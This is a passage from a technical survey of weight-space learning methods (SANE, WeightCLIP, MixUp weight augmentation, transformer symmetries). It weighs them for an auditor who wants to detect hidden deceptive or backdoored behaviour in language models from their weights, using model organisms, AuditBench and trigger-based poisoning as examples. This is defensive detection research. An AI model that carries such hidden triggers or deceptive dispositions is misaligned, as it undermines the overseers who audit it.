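### More models or more kinds of model

SANE's first version still needed zoos of a single architecture, because it standardised each layer's weights across the zoo. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025) replaced this step in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*. Before comparing each token with its reconstruction, they subtract the token's mean from both and divide both by the token's standard deviation, excluding padding. This doesn't require models to have matching layers, so the encoder can train on collections of mixed architectures.

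They then varied the collection, using 50 to 300 ResNet-18 models trained on one, two or three image datasets. To judge an encoder, they sampled new embeddings near those of five trained examples, decoded them into working networks and measured how well the best of these classified images. The generated networks averaged 23.3% accuracy over five datasets when the encoder was pretrained on 100 CIFAR-10 models, 16.4% with 100 CIFAR-100 models, and 49.5% with both sets together.

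The combined collection was also twice as large. When Falk and colleagues trained the single-dataset encoders on as many models as the mixed one, the mixed encoder was still better, but by much less. Adding more models of one kind stopped helping sooner than adding models of several kinds. But spreading a small collection over several datasets made the results worse.

This is mildly encouraging for an auditor, since public models are varied and plentiful. But generating a network requires a decoder that reconstructs weights accurately, and the last section showed that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee good probes. Falk and colleagues fitted no probes, so they have no results for either few or many labels, and they used no language models.

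### Two thousand models from Hugging Face

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* describes pretraining on real public models. Its 2,000 training models came from searches for image classification, segmentation, depth estimation and object detection. About 42% were transformers, 22% were convolutional networks, and 31% had names that didn't indicate their architecture. Half seemed to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other half had no information about their training data. The largest model had 1.3 billion weights. Together the models had 171 billion, about two and a half times as many as Llama 3.3 70B.

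The researchers made two changes to SANE besides the new normalisation. They cut each layer as one continuous list, which reduced the padding from 20% of a token to 0.01%. They also computed position codes from a fixed formula, because learned codes would have taken too much memory.

They also left out the reordered copies. To reorder neurons safely one has to know which weights belong together, and for an undocumented model nobody had written this down. They used only noise and masking as augmentations. An auditor would face the same difficulty, so the two proposed savings don't combine as easily as one might hope: the public collection that makes pretraining cheap is also the one whose symmetries are hardest to use. (For a popular architecture such as Llama, someone could work out the symmetries once for all its fine-tuned versions.)

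The researchers compared this encoder with two they had pretrained on purpose-built zoos of ResNet-18 models. They fitted linear probes on the embeddings of ResNets from three zoos and reported these values of $R^2$.

| Property and test zoo | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 zoo | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 zoo | Pretrained on public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
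| Accuracy, Tiny ImageNet | 95.0% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| Generalisation gap, CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 77.6% | 53.8% |
| Generalisation gap, CIFAR-100 | 91.9% | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| Generalisation gap, Tiny ImageNet | 88.8% | 88.9% | 85.1% |

Pretraining on public models gave worse results in every row, and also for predicting the epoch. The comparison favours the purpose-built zoos, because their networks have the same architecture as the test networks. Some of the drop may come from leaving out reordered copies. But the models an auditor suspects may also share one familiar architecture, and a smaller collection of similar models could then be better for pretraining.

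The researchers suggest that an embedding varies more when it has to describe many architectures, and that a nonlinear probe might recover the lost accuracy. A nonlinear probe usually needs more labels than a linear one, so using it would offset some of the reduction in labels that the auditor gets from pretraining.

These probes came closer to the auditor's situation than any others in this line of work, although the study didn't vary the number of labels. The labelled set was 100 ResNets with seven checkpoints each, and 70% of it went to training, which gives 490 examples from only 70 training runs. A network's accuracy changes a great deal between the first epoch and the 25th, so each checkpoint gave the probe a new value to learn from, whereas seven checkpoints of one deceptive model may all have the label "deceptive".

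Public pretraining looked much better when used to generate networks. The researchers generated starting weights for 25 architectures and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. After one epoch, the networks averaged 45.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% both for random starting weights and for weights from an encoder pretrained on the CIFAR-10 zoo. But each generated network started from the embedding of an already trained ImageNet model, so the advantage over random weights depends partly on how much of that model encoding and decoding preserve. Before fine-tuning, the generated networks did barely better than chance.

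The amount of pretraining data mattered more than its similarity to the target. An encoder pretrained on 360 public ResNets generated ResNets with 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. An encoder pretrained on 2,000 public vision transformers, which supplied about 17 times as many tokens, generated ResNets with 31.4% accuracy.

In the same study, the researchers used the encoder, which was pretrained on vision models, to produce starting weights for GPT-2, an old language model with about 125 million weights. Training converged faster from these weights than from random ones. The researchers note that some of the vision models may have learned from images and text together. The encoder evidently preserves something useful about weights from another modality. However, the researchers fitted no probe to language models, so their results don't show whether two versions of GPT-2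 that behave differently would get different embeddings.

### How little fine-tuning changes

Most public language models are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) measures how models related in this way are laid out in weight space. The zoo has ten vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet and 240 models fine-tuned from them on CIFAR-100. The fine-tuned models were on average 325 from the pretrained model they started from, while the pretrained models were 2,753 apart.

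An encoder trained to reconstruct complete weights would therefore mainly learn to encode the ancestor. If the reported averages and spreads are accurate, an embedding that recorded only which of the ten ancestors a model came from could reconstruct about 94% of the variation in this zoo. Everything that fine-tuning added, including any hidden behaviour, would be in the remaining 6%.

Even that remainder may reflect how the models were trained more than what they learned. Models fine-tuned with the optimiser AdamW moved an average distance of 448 from their ancestor, while those fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent moved 3.2. If organisms and controls were trained with different optimisers, a detector could tell them apart almost entirely by that difference. Falk and colleagues did not test probes on few labels, and their zoo has no language models.

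When the base model is known, the auditor can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and encode only the difference. A LoRA adapter already represents this difference.

### Five thousand faces

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) applied SANE to adapters for an image generator. Each adapter makes the generator draw one particular synthetic face, and its labels record features such as baldness or eyeglasses. They took 8,192 adapters from a public collection of 64,974 and used about 5,734 of them for training. They trained the autoencoder on reconstruction alone, without a contrastive loss or labels.

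All the adapters have rank one and belong to the same base model, so each consists of 99,648 numbers. The encoder splits these into 312 tokens and turns each token into 256 numbers. Grävinghoff and colleagues keep the tokens separate instead of averaging them, so the embedding has 79,872 numbers, only a fifth fewer than the adapter.

To find a direction for baldness they fitted a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. With the centred embeddings as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the centred labels in $y$, the direction $v$ minimises

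$$\lVert Zv-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to an embedding and decoding the result made the hair recede and then disappear, while the rest of the face stayed much the same. A baldness direction fitted on the raw adapter weights, without an encoder, produced the same kind of edit.

Editing a feature is different from classifying it, but a direction that changes a feature so cleanly must be related to it. Grävinghoff and colleagues also found that features with a higher AUC on held-out adapters gave better edits. So the experiment gives no evidence that pretraining made the features easier for a linear probe to find.

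The mathematics of ridge regression makes this less surprising. The score that the fitted rule gives a new embedding $z$ can be written as

$$s(z)=k(z)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

where $K$ contains the inner products of all pairs of training embeddings and $k(z)$ the inner products of $z$ with each of them. The embeddings enter only through these products. If an encoder left all of them as they were among the raw weights, the probe would give the same scores and need just as many labels. To save labels, pretraining has to change the products so that models with the same property become more alike relative to the others. Reconstruction gives the encoder no reason to do this for a particular property.

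The autoencoder also left the variation spread across many directions. The strongest direction held 3.1% of the variance, and the strongest 256 together held 40.9%. Concentrating the variation in a few directions would have lowered the effective dimension. With 5,734 labels and 79,872 coefficients, the probe could fit the training labels perfectly, and Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't determine a unique direction.

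They never fitted the direction on only a few labels, and none of their models were language models. They also drew their labels from a much larger pool than an auditor would have. About 2.5% of the faces are bald, or about 143 in the training set, so collecting 15 bald examples by labelling adapters at random would take about 600 labels.

### What robustness does for a probe

In another experiment, the learned space was clearly more robust to noise than the adapter weights. Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to adapters and to embeddings, scaled in each case to the standard deviation of the values. At 0.75 of a standard deviation, most of the altered adapters produced textures instead of faces, while the embeddings still decoded into recognisable people. The faces decoded from embeddings began to break down only at a full standard deviation.

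This robustness is of little direct use to a detector, because it comes from the decoder turning a slightly wrong embedding back into a working adapter, and a detector has no decoder. The two spaces might differ in how well a probe works on noisy inputs, but the experiment didn't measure that.

One might hope to use the robustness for augmentation, by giving the probe many noisy copies of each labelled embedding. For a linear probe with squared error this achieves nothing new. If the noise in each entry has variance $s^2$ and there are $n$ labelled models, the expected error of a probe with coefficients $w$ on the noisy copies is

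$$\lVert Zw-y\rVert^2+n s^2\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is ridge regression with $\lambda = ns^2$. The auditor can get the same effect by setting the penalty directly. Decoding the noisy embeddings into new adapters might be more useful, because the auditor could run each one and check whether it still has the behaviour. This would cost less than training new organisms, though nobody knows whether a rare, triggered behaviour survives as well as a face does.

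In another measurement, encoding and decoding an adapter once lost about 0.4% of the variation in its weights but changed the generated picture by 0.23 on LPIPS, a scale of visible difference. Nine more rounds added only 0.13. If a loss this small is visible in a face, a reconstruction score near 100% can't guarantee that an embedding has kept a subtle disposition.

Grävinghoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder on adapters of rank one and two together, by reserving space for the larger rank and marking the unused half as padding. A shared embedding like this would help an auditor, whose adapters are likely to differ in rank, because plain lists of weights of different lengths can't go into one linear probe. The mixed autoencoder restored rank-one adapters less well, with an average LPIPS of 0.29 instead of 0.22. Neither version is built to ignore changes to an adapter's two matrices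 that leave their product the same.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

The 64,974 adapters represent only 9,256 faces, with a median of six adapters per face. Grävinghoff and colleagues split the adapters at random into training and test sets, so adapters for the same person could end up in both. They point out that this inflates their held-out AUC, and they leave a split by person to later work. The overlap matters little for the pictures, which are their main evidence.

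The same fault could invalidate a test of a detector. If a face has six adapters in the full collection, a test adapter for that face has about a 37% chance of having at least one sibling in the training set. A detector that simply copied the label of a training sibling, and guessed when there was none, would score about 68% on such a test set but only 50% on new faces.

Collections of model organisms are more exposed to this problem, because the auditor uses nearly all the models instead of a small sample. If 56 models form 14 groups of four, as in AuditBench, and a random 70% are used for training, about 98% of the test models will have a sibling in the training set. The useless detector would then score 99%. To hold out whole groups, the auditor has to know which models belong to each. The documentation of downloaded models may not include this, but distances between weights should identify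 most groups, given how closely the fine-tuned vision transformers cluster around their ancestors.

### Training data as a cheaper label

Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, guide pretraining with a label that many models already have, the dataset that produced them. Besides the SANE autoencoder they train a second encoder, which turns a sample of images from a dataset into an embedding $e$. A contrastive loss then pulls each token embedding of a model towards the embedding of the model's own dataset and away from those of other datasets. For $B$ windows of $L$ tokens it is

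$$-\frac{1}{BL}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)},e^{(i)})/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)},e^{(j)})/T\big)},$$

with $\mathrm{sim}$ and $T$ as in NT-Xent. A matching term pulls the dataset embeddings towards the models.

This loss pulls a hundred separately trained networks towards the embedding of one dataset, whereas using reordered copies would only pull each network towards copies of itself. The resulting pairs are close to those that Arora and colleagues assume in their theory, with datasets as the classes.

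The main zoo had 10,000 checkpoints of small image classifiers, taken from five consecutive epochs of 100 training runs on each of 20 datasets. Asefaw and colleagues classified each model by the datasets of its nearest neighbours in the embedding. This identified the right dataset for 77% of models without the new loss and 98% with it. Consecutive checkpoints are nearly identical, so this kind of test is demanding only if all five from a run are on the same side of the train/test split. In another test, they used a sample of images as a query, and the closest model had been trained on the dataset the images came from in 95% of cases.

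These tests used datasets from the encoder's own training. For ResNets and datasets new to the encoder, the models it retrieved averaged 26.3% accuracy before fine-tuning, essentially the same as the 25.8% for TANS, an older retrieval method. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the encoder's models reached 55.6% and those from TANS reached 43.2%. So some of the benefit carries over to new datasets, but much less than the jump from 77% to 98% would suggest.

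An auditor could try the same with language models, using samples of fine-tuning text in place of images. The auditor would need to know the fine-tuning data only for the models used in pretraining. The encoder could then embed a suspect model from its weights alone, and the auditor would still train the probe on the 30 organisms and their controls. If models trained on flattering conversations had similar embeddings, a probe for flattery might well need fewer labels.

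It could also fail on hidden behaviours. If one training example in a hundred contains a trigger, a summary of the whole dataset will closely resemble a summary of the clean version, and the loss may pull the poisoned model towards harmless ones. Two organisms with the same disposition, one trained on conversations and the other on synthetic documents, could end up far apart. Goel and colleagues found that thousands of labels from one form of training hardly helped with another, and dataset labels might have the same weakness.

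Asefaw and colleagues worked only with image classifiers, used one architecture per zoo, and didn't test how many labels it takes to train a probe on the aligned embedding. Their labels are easy to collect where they exist, but half of the 2,000 models from Hugging Face had no information about their training data.

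## Augmenting the weights of networks that encode images and shapes

An auditor who can't collect more labelled models may still be able to improve a detector by augmenting the ones they have. In *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) report that augmentation raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, which they equate with the gain from training on ten times more networks. If that carried over to model organisms, a detector trained on 30 of them with augmentation would be about as accurate as one trained on 300 without it.

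### One shape, many networks

The networks in these experiments are implicit neural representations, small networks that each reproduce one image or shape. For a photograph, the network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there. For a 3D shape, it returns the point's distance to the surface, with a sign that shows whether the point is inside or outside. The shape networks had three inputs, four hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output, for a total of 3,329 weights and biases. An encoder takes these numbers as input and must predict the object's category, such as chair.

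Encoders are poor at classifying 3D objects from the weights of the networks that encode them. On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D objects in 40 categories, their best accuracy was about 16%, while classifiers that use points on the objects' surfaces reach about 90%.

Fitting the same shape from a different random start gives different weights but nearly the same function. Shamsian and colleagues call each of these networks a neural view of the shape. They fitted ten views of every object in ModelNet40 and Fashion-MNIST, and five of every image in CIFAR-10. *Data Augmentations in Deep Weight Spaces*, an earlier workshop paper by Shamsian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reports totals of 123,000 networks for ModelNet40 and 700,000 for Fashion-MNIST.

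The study uses two encoders, DWS, which is built from layers that respect reordering, and a graph neural network (GNN). Both ignore the order of the neurons by design. Reordered copies would not have helped train them, so Shamsian and colleagues left reordering out, and any gains from augmentation came from other changes to the weights.

### Four tests of overfitting

With one view per object, the encoders began to overfit after 5–10% of training. Using ten views reduced the overfitting but didn't eliminate it, and the encoders did better on new objects.

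Shamsian and colleagues then trained on one to nine views of each clothing image and tested on networks that were either new views of the training images or views of images the encoder had never seen. Accuracy rose on both as they added views, and the gap stayed small. An encoder trained on one view of a shoe was therefore only slightly more accurate on a second view of that shoe than on a view of a new shoe.

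The next test kept the number of training networks at 10,000 and varied the number of views per image, from 10,000 images with one view each to 1,000 images with ten views each. Accuracy was about the same throughout. In the earlier formula for correlated models, this corresponds to a correlation close to zero between views of the same image.

Smaller encoders did not help. The largest one tested, with four hidden layers of width 32, still overfitted but had the best test accuracy. Shamsian and colleagues conclude that the overfitting is caused by too little variety among the training networks rather than the encoder's size.

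### Changes that keep the label

Some augmentations change the image but keep its category. Rotating the object by a matrix $R$ means replacing the first weight matrix $W_1$ with $W_1R$, and shifting it by $t$ means adding $W_1t$ to the first bias, so both change only the first layer. They have no obvious counterpart for a language model, since no simple change to its weights has the same effect as rewording every prompt.

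Other augmentations work on any list of numbers. Shamsian and colleagues set a random 10% of the weights to zero, or added noise with a standard deviation about a third that of each layer's weights. These changes slightly and randomly alter the function the network computes.

The remaining changes are exact symmetries of the sine function, which these networks use as their activation. Since $\sin(-x)=-\sin(x)$, one can flip the sign of a layer's weights and biases and of the weights that follow:

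$$W_{l+1}\sin(W_l a+b_l)=-W_{l+1}\sin(-W_l a-b_l).$$

Adding a multiple of $\pi$ to the bias also changes at most the sign, so for any whole number $k$

$$W_{l+1}\sin(W_l a+b_l)=(-1)^k\,W_{l+1}\sin(W_l a+b_l+k\pi).$$

A neuron with a weighted sum of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes $2\sin(0.5)\approx 0.96$. It contributes the same amount after a flip, $-2\sin(-0.5)$, and after a phase shift, $-2\sin(0.5+\pi)$.

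As with reordering, such copies add no new evidence about the label. They can still help because neither encoder has these symmetries built in, so both must learn them from examples.

### Blending two networks

MixUp, a method borrowed from image classification, creates a network with a new function. It takes two labelled networks $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and averages both the weights and the labels:

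$$\tilde\theta=\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\,p\cdot\theta_2,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2 .$$

Here $p$ reorders the neurons of the second network. Plain MixUp keeps the original order, a second version draws $p$ at random, and the aligned version chooses $p$ to bring the two networks as close together as possible.

The toy network with neurons A and B shows why alignment should matter. Averaging it with a reordered copy of itself blends A with B and gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights 2 and 0.5, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1.5. For the inputs 2 and 1, the averaged network outputs 14.5, while the original and the copy both output 7. Aligning the copy before averaging would return the original network.

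### The results behind the tenfold figure

The table gives percent accuracy on new objects. All columns use one view per object except the last, which uses ten real views (five for CIFAR-10) without augmentation.

| Dataset and encoder | No augmentation | Sign flips | Noise | Plain MixUp | Aligned MixUp | Five or ten real views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, DWS | 16.2 | 20.1 | 14.1 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
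| ModelNet40, GNN | 8.8 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 20.5 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DWS | 68.3 | 71.4 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GNN | 68.8 | 72.7 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DWS | 39.4 | 31.0 | 38.4 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10, GNN | 38.1 | 35.8 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 46.6 | 46.5 |

The largest gain and the tenfold saving come from different datasets. The gain of 18 points is the GNN's rise from 8.8% to 26.9% on ModelNet40. With ten real views the GNN reaches 34.5%, so MixUp provides only about 70% of the gain from the extra networks. MixUp comes closest to matching ten views on Fashion-MNIST, where it gains 7 to 11 points.

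"Ten times more data" here means ten views of the same objects. The test with 10,000 networks suggests that new images would have helped about as much, at least for DWS on Fashion-MNIST. But even with one view per image, Fashion-MNIST provided 55,000 labelled training networks, so MixUp saved the researchers from needing 550,000. The experiment doesn't show that MixUp would make 30 networks as useful as 300.

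The exact symmetries helped much less than MixUp and sometimes lowered accuracy. Sign flips raised accuracy on ModelNet40 and Fashion-MNIST but lowered it on CIFAR-10, by 8 points for DWS. Phase shifts did more harm, cutting DWS's accuracy from 16.2% to 4.7% on ModelNet40 and from 68.3% to 58.2% on Fashion-MNIST, even though a shifted network computes exactly the same function as the original. A likely reason, which Shao and colleagues gave for augmentation in general, is that the encoder uses capacity on networks that don't appear in the test set, since ordinary training rarely produces biases shifted by several multiples of $\pi$. An auditor therefore can't assume that an augmentation is harmless because it preserves the label.

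### Why MixUp helps

One explanation is that blending two aligned networks produces another working network. Researchers have found that networks trained on the same task can often be averaged after alignment with little loss of accuracy, a property called linear mode connectivity. Shamsian and colleagues suggest that a blend of two networks that encode similar images should also encode a similar image.

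Their results support this only weakly. For DWS on ModelNet40, plain MixUp reached 27.0%, MixUp with a random reordering 26.6% and aligned MixUp 27.4%. Blends of unaligned networks helped nearly as much as aligned ones, even though the toy example suggests they should be mostly nonsense as images. Shamsian and colleagues call the small advantage of alignment surprising, and suspect that their alignment method is imperfect and misses the sign flips.

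They also tested the parts of MixUp separately with DWS on Fashion-MNIST. Softening the labels alone raised accuracy from 68.3% to 69.2%, and averaging the weights alone raised it to 72.4%, compared with 74.4% for both together. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the training networks harder to memorise. That would reassure an auditor who doubts that blended models mean anything, but it would also make MixUp a form of regularisation, which can't add information about a disposition beyond what the organisms already contain.

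### Contrastive pretraining with fewer labels

Shamsian and colleagues also used their augmentations to make the paired views for contrastive pretraining. They pretrained each encoder without labels, added a small classifier and trained the whole network on 5% to 20% of the labelled training set. The table gives accuracy in percent for DWS.

| Share of labels | Fashion-MNIST, no pretraining | Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | CIFAR-10, no pretraining | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
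|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.6 | 59.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| 10% | 54.0 | 61.7 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| 15% | 59.3 | 63.3 | 26.4 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 57.6 | 64.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

They put the gains at 5 to 10 points. On both datasets, the pretrained encoder with 5% of the labels did about as well as the unpretrained one with 15%. This is one of the few direct measurements of how many labels pretraining saves, and the saving is about threefold. Dordevic's figure of thirteen was for predicting accuracy, which seems to be an easy case.

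The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of pretraining. The unpretrained encoder apparently had no augmentation, so using MixUp on the labelled networks alone might have narrowed the gap. 5% of the Fashion-MNIST training set is still 2,750 networks, or about 275 for each type of clothing.

### Building the sign flips in

If an encoder gains from training on sign-flipped copies, it might gain more from having the symmetry built in. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) introduces such an encoder, ScaleGMN, and shows that the sign of each neuron in a sine network can be flipped separately. A network with four hidden layers of 32 neurons therefore has $2^{128}$ sign-flipped versions, whereas the formula of Shamsian and colleagues, which flips whole layers, gives only 16.

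On Fashion-MNIST, ScaleGMN reached about 80% with one view per image and no augmentation. Four encoders without the built-in symmetry reached 67% to 69%, and augmented copies raised this only to 70–72%. ScaleGMN also did about as well as the GNN of Shamsian and colleagues trained with MixUp or with ten real views, though this comparison is rough because each study made its own networks. On this dataset, much of what the encoder learned from ten views may therefore have been a symmetry that could have been built into its design.

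The advantage depends on the design and the dataset. The encoder in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024), which also has sign and scaling symmetries built in, beat the next best by 2.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. ScaleGMN reached 38.8% on CIFAR-10 with one view per image and 57.0% with 20, so real views contain a lot that reordering and sign flips don't.

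Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tried augmentation on a task closer to auditing, ranking ReLU image classifiers by accuracy from their weights. Adding copies with rescaled neurons, which compute the same function, lowered Kendall's $\tau$ from 0.919 to 0.847 for one encoder and from 0.927 to 0.891 for another. ScaleGMN, which ignores scale, scored 0.928. Rescaling therefore can't have removed anything essential, and the ordinary encoders probably failed to learn the unlimited family of rescalings from examples.

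Another approach is to prevent different views from arising. In *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification*, Gielisse and van Gemert (2025) fitted every image in a few steps from one shared starting network, and gave the classifier only each fitted network's difference from that starting network. They also trained the starting network so that the fitted networks would be easy to classify. An ordinary transformer with no built-in symmetries then reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without augmentation.

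An auditor couldn't tune the starting point this way, because other people have already trained the suspect models. But models fine-tuned from the same base share a starting point, which the auditor can subtract from their weights. The auditor's collection may then lack much of the variation that made extra views so valuable for image networks, so augmentation would have less to correct.

### Retraining an organism with a new seed

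To make a second view of an organism, an auditor would train it again on the same data with a new random seed. For a shape network, this takes 1,000 steps on about 3,000 weights. For a language model, it takes another full fine-tuning run, so ten views of each of 30 organisms would take 300 runs. Shamsian and colleagues showed that new views were as useful as new images, but an auditor needs a training run for either a new view or a new organism, so that result alone does not reduce the number of runs.

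This result probably doesn't transfer to organisms. Image networks that start from random weights end up far apart even when they encode the same picture. Two organisms fine-tuned from one base on the same data should end up much closer, and would share every quirk of their recipe. New seeds of a familiar organism could then be very easy for a detector to classify and new recipes very hard, whereas Shamsian and colleagues found only a small gap. The auditor could check by running that study's second test on organisms, with new seeds of the training recipes in one test set and new recipes in the other. If the gap is large, training more seeds is a poor use of compute.

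### Half deceptive

MixUp avoids retraining, but it requires a label for the blended model. Suppose an auditor averages the weights of a deceptive model organism and an honest control fine-tuned from the same base model. MixUp would label the result 0.5, but that label is a guess about the model's disposition. The blend has half of each fine-tuning update, which does not guarantee that it deceives half as often. A behaviour with a sharp threshold might vanish at half strength or survive intact.

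For the simplest detector the guess does no harm, and hardly any good. Take a linear probe on an embedding that is itself linear in the weights, and let $e_i$ be the probe's error on model $i$. Its error on a blend is then $\lambda e_i+(1-\lambda)e_j$, and the average squared error over all pairs is

$$\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)\,\overline{e^2}+2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\bar e^{\,2},$$

where the bars denote averages over the labelled models. Ordinary least squares with a constant term already minimises the first part and makes the second zero, so the blends leave the probe as it was. With a penalty on large coefficients, training on equal blends has the same effect as doubling the penalty. MixUp can do more than this only if the encoder is nonlinear and trains on the blends too.

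Language models provide some evidence on blended labels. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (*WaXup*, 2026) used blends to train introspection adapters. They started with 520 of the Qwen3-14B models made by Shenoy and colleagues and averaged pairs from the same category of behaviour. This gave 16,778 additional training targets without new fine-tuning. Averaging did not require aligning neurons first, because all the models share a base.

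Labels weighted by $\lambda$ worked less well here than a description of both behaviours. If one model brings up people whose surnames begin with M and the other writes in metaphors of frozen lakes, the target for the blended model is a sentence saying it has both habits. Boëlle and colleagues also told the blended model during training that it had two behaviours. They assume, based on earlier work on merging, that a blend keeps both behaviours, which is plausible for habits like these but less certain for a behaviour that is rarely triggered.

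On AuditBench, whose behaviours were new to the adapter, the share of answers that pointed to the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. The gain was 7.3 points for models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO against confession, but only 0.4 points for those trained on synthetic documents and then with KTO. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that the models trained on synthetic documents are too unlike the training models, and note that blending can't create behaviours that none of the original models has.

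They also tried changes that leave the description unchanged. On models trained for ordinary language tasks, noise made little difference. Multiplying each fine-tuning update by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 raised the average grade from 4.64 to 4.80 out of 5, and blending raised it to 4.87. On AuditBench, random scaling stopped the adapter from getting worse late in training but did not improve its best score.

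WaXup confirms that blending can help with hidden behaviours in language models, but it doesn't repeat the tenfold figure. Boëlle and colleagues varied the number of real training models only for the ordinary language tasks. As they added real models, grades on test models fine-tuned with unfamiliar settings rose faster with blending than without it. They made no such comparison for hidden behaviours, and the AuditBench experiment started from 520 labelled models. Han and colleagues note that researchers have applied weight-space augmentation mainly to implicit neural representations, so there is little other evidence.

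An auditor could run the blends instead of guessing their labels. Fifteen organisms and 15 controls give 225 mixed pairs, and since the auditor knows the triggers, they can use a set of prompts and a judge to measure how often each blend shows the behaviour. Those rates would replace the guessed labels of 0.5. They would also show whether the disposition fades gradually or disappears at some threshold, which the auditor can't learn from the original 30 labels. The blends would still reflect only the training recipes of the same 30 runs.

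## Augmentation and built-in invariance in transformers

The image and shape networks in the last section had no attention layers, and attention gives language models symmetries beyond reordering neurons. Wolanowsky and colleagues worked out the symmetries of a complete small language model and built an encoder based on them. They compared it with a plain network that took the same weights as input, with and without augmentation.

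### What can change places in a language model

The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, which predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. An embedding matrix turns each token into a row of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream. A series of blocks then updates this row by adding the outputs of two layers per block: an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. An unembedding matrix turns the final row into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

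The hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer can swap places, as A and B did in the toy network, and each block can have its own order.

The $d$ entries of the residual stream can change places too, but only if the whole model uses the same new order. Each layer adds its output to the stream entry by entry, so a layer with a different order would add values to the wrong entries. *GradMetaNet* (2025) describes how these additions force all the layers to share one order. The normalisation steps before each layer still work, because the mean and standard deviation of a row don't depend on the order of its entries, but their scale and shift values must be reordered in the same way.

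An attention layer has $H$ heads that work in parallel. In head $h$, the query matrix $Q_h$ and key matrix $K_h$ determine how strongly each token draws on each other token, and the value matrix $V_h$ and output matrix $O_h$ determine what information it receives. If the rows of $X$ are the normalised rows of the tokens, the layer adds

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XQ_hK_h^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)XV_hO_h$$

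to the residual stream. Here $k$ is the width of a head, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so whole heads can change places as long as each head's four matrices stay together.

### Matrices that cancel

The query and key matrices appear in this formula only as a product. For any invertible matrix $G$ of size $k\times k$,

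$$(Q_hG)(K_hG^{-\top})^{\top}=Q_hGG^{-1}K_h^{\top}=Q_hK_h^{\top},$$

so the model can absorb $G$ into one matrix and its inverse into the other without any effect on its answers. The same holds for $V_hG$ and $G^{-1}O_h$, with a separate choice of $G$. Zhao lists both among the symmetries of attention. They are called general-linear symmetries, after the mathematical name for the group of invertible matrices.

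A head with $d=k=2$ is enough to see the cancellation. Take

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The altered matrices are

$$QG=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad KG^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the product is the same before and after:

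$$QK^{\top}=(QG)(KG^{-\top})^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer of neurons has a finite number of orderings, but there are infinitely many choices of $G$, and its entries can be arbitrarily large. For example, $Q$ can be multiplied by 1,000 and $K$ divided by 1,000. The larger models in the experiments have six blocks and $d=320$. In a version with one head per block, the matrices $G$ have $6\cdot2\cdot320^2$, or about 1.2 million, adjustable entries, while the smallest of these models has about 3.8 million weights.

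Wolanowsky and colleagues also include the order of the vocabulary among the symmetries. If the rows of the embedding matrix and the columns of the unembedding matrix are reordered in the same way, the model makes the same predictions, provided the tokenizer's indices are changed to match. With the old tokenizer, it would produce gibberish. An auditor may not want an encoder that ignores vocabulary order if the models being audited all share a tokenizer. A disposition to favour Russia concerns particular tokens, and such an encoder has to work out which tokens those are from the other weights. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that an earlier graph method labels each token's node with its index when the models share a tokenizer.

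### Where the list is too short or too long

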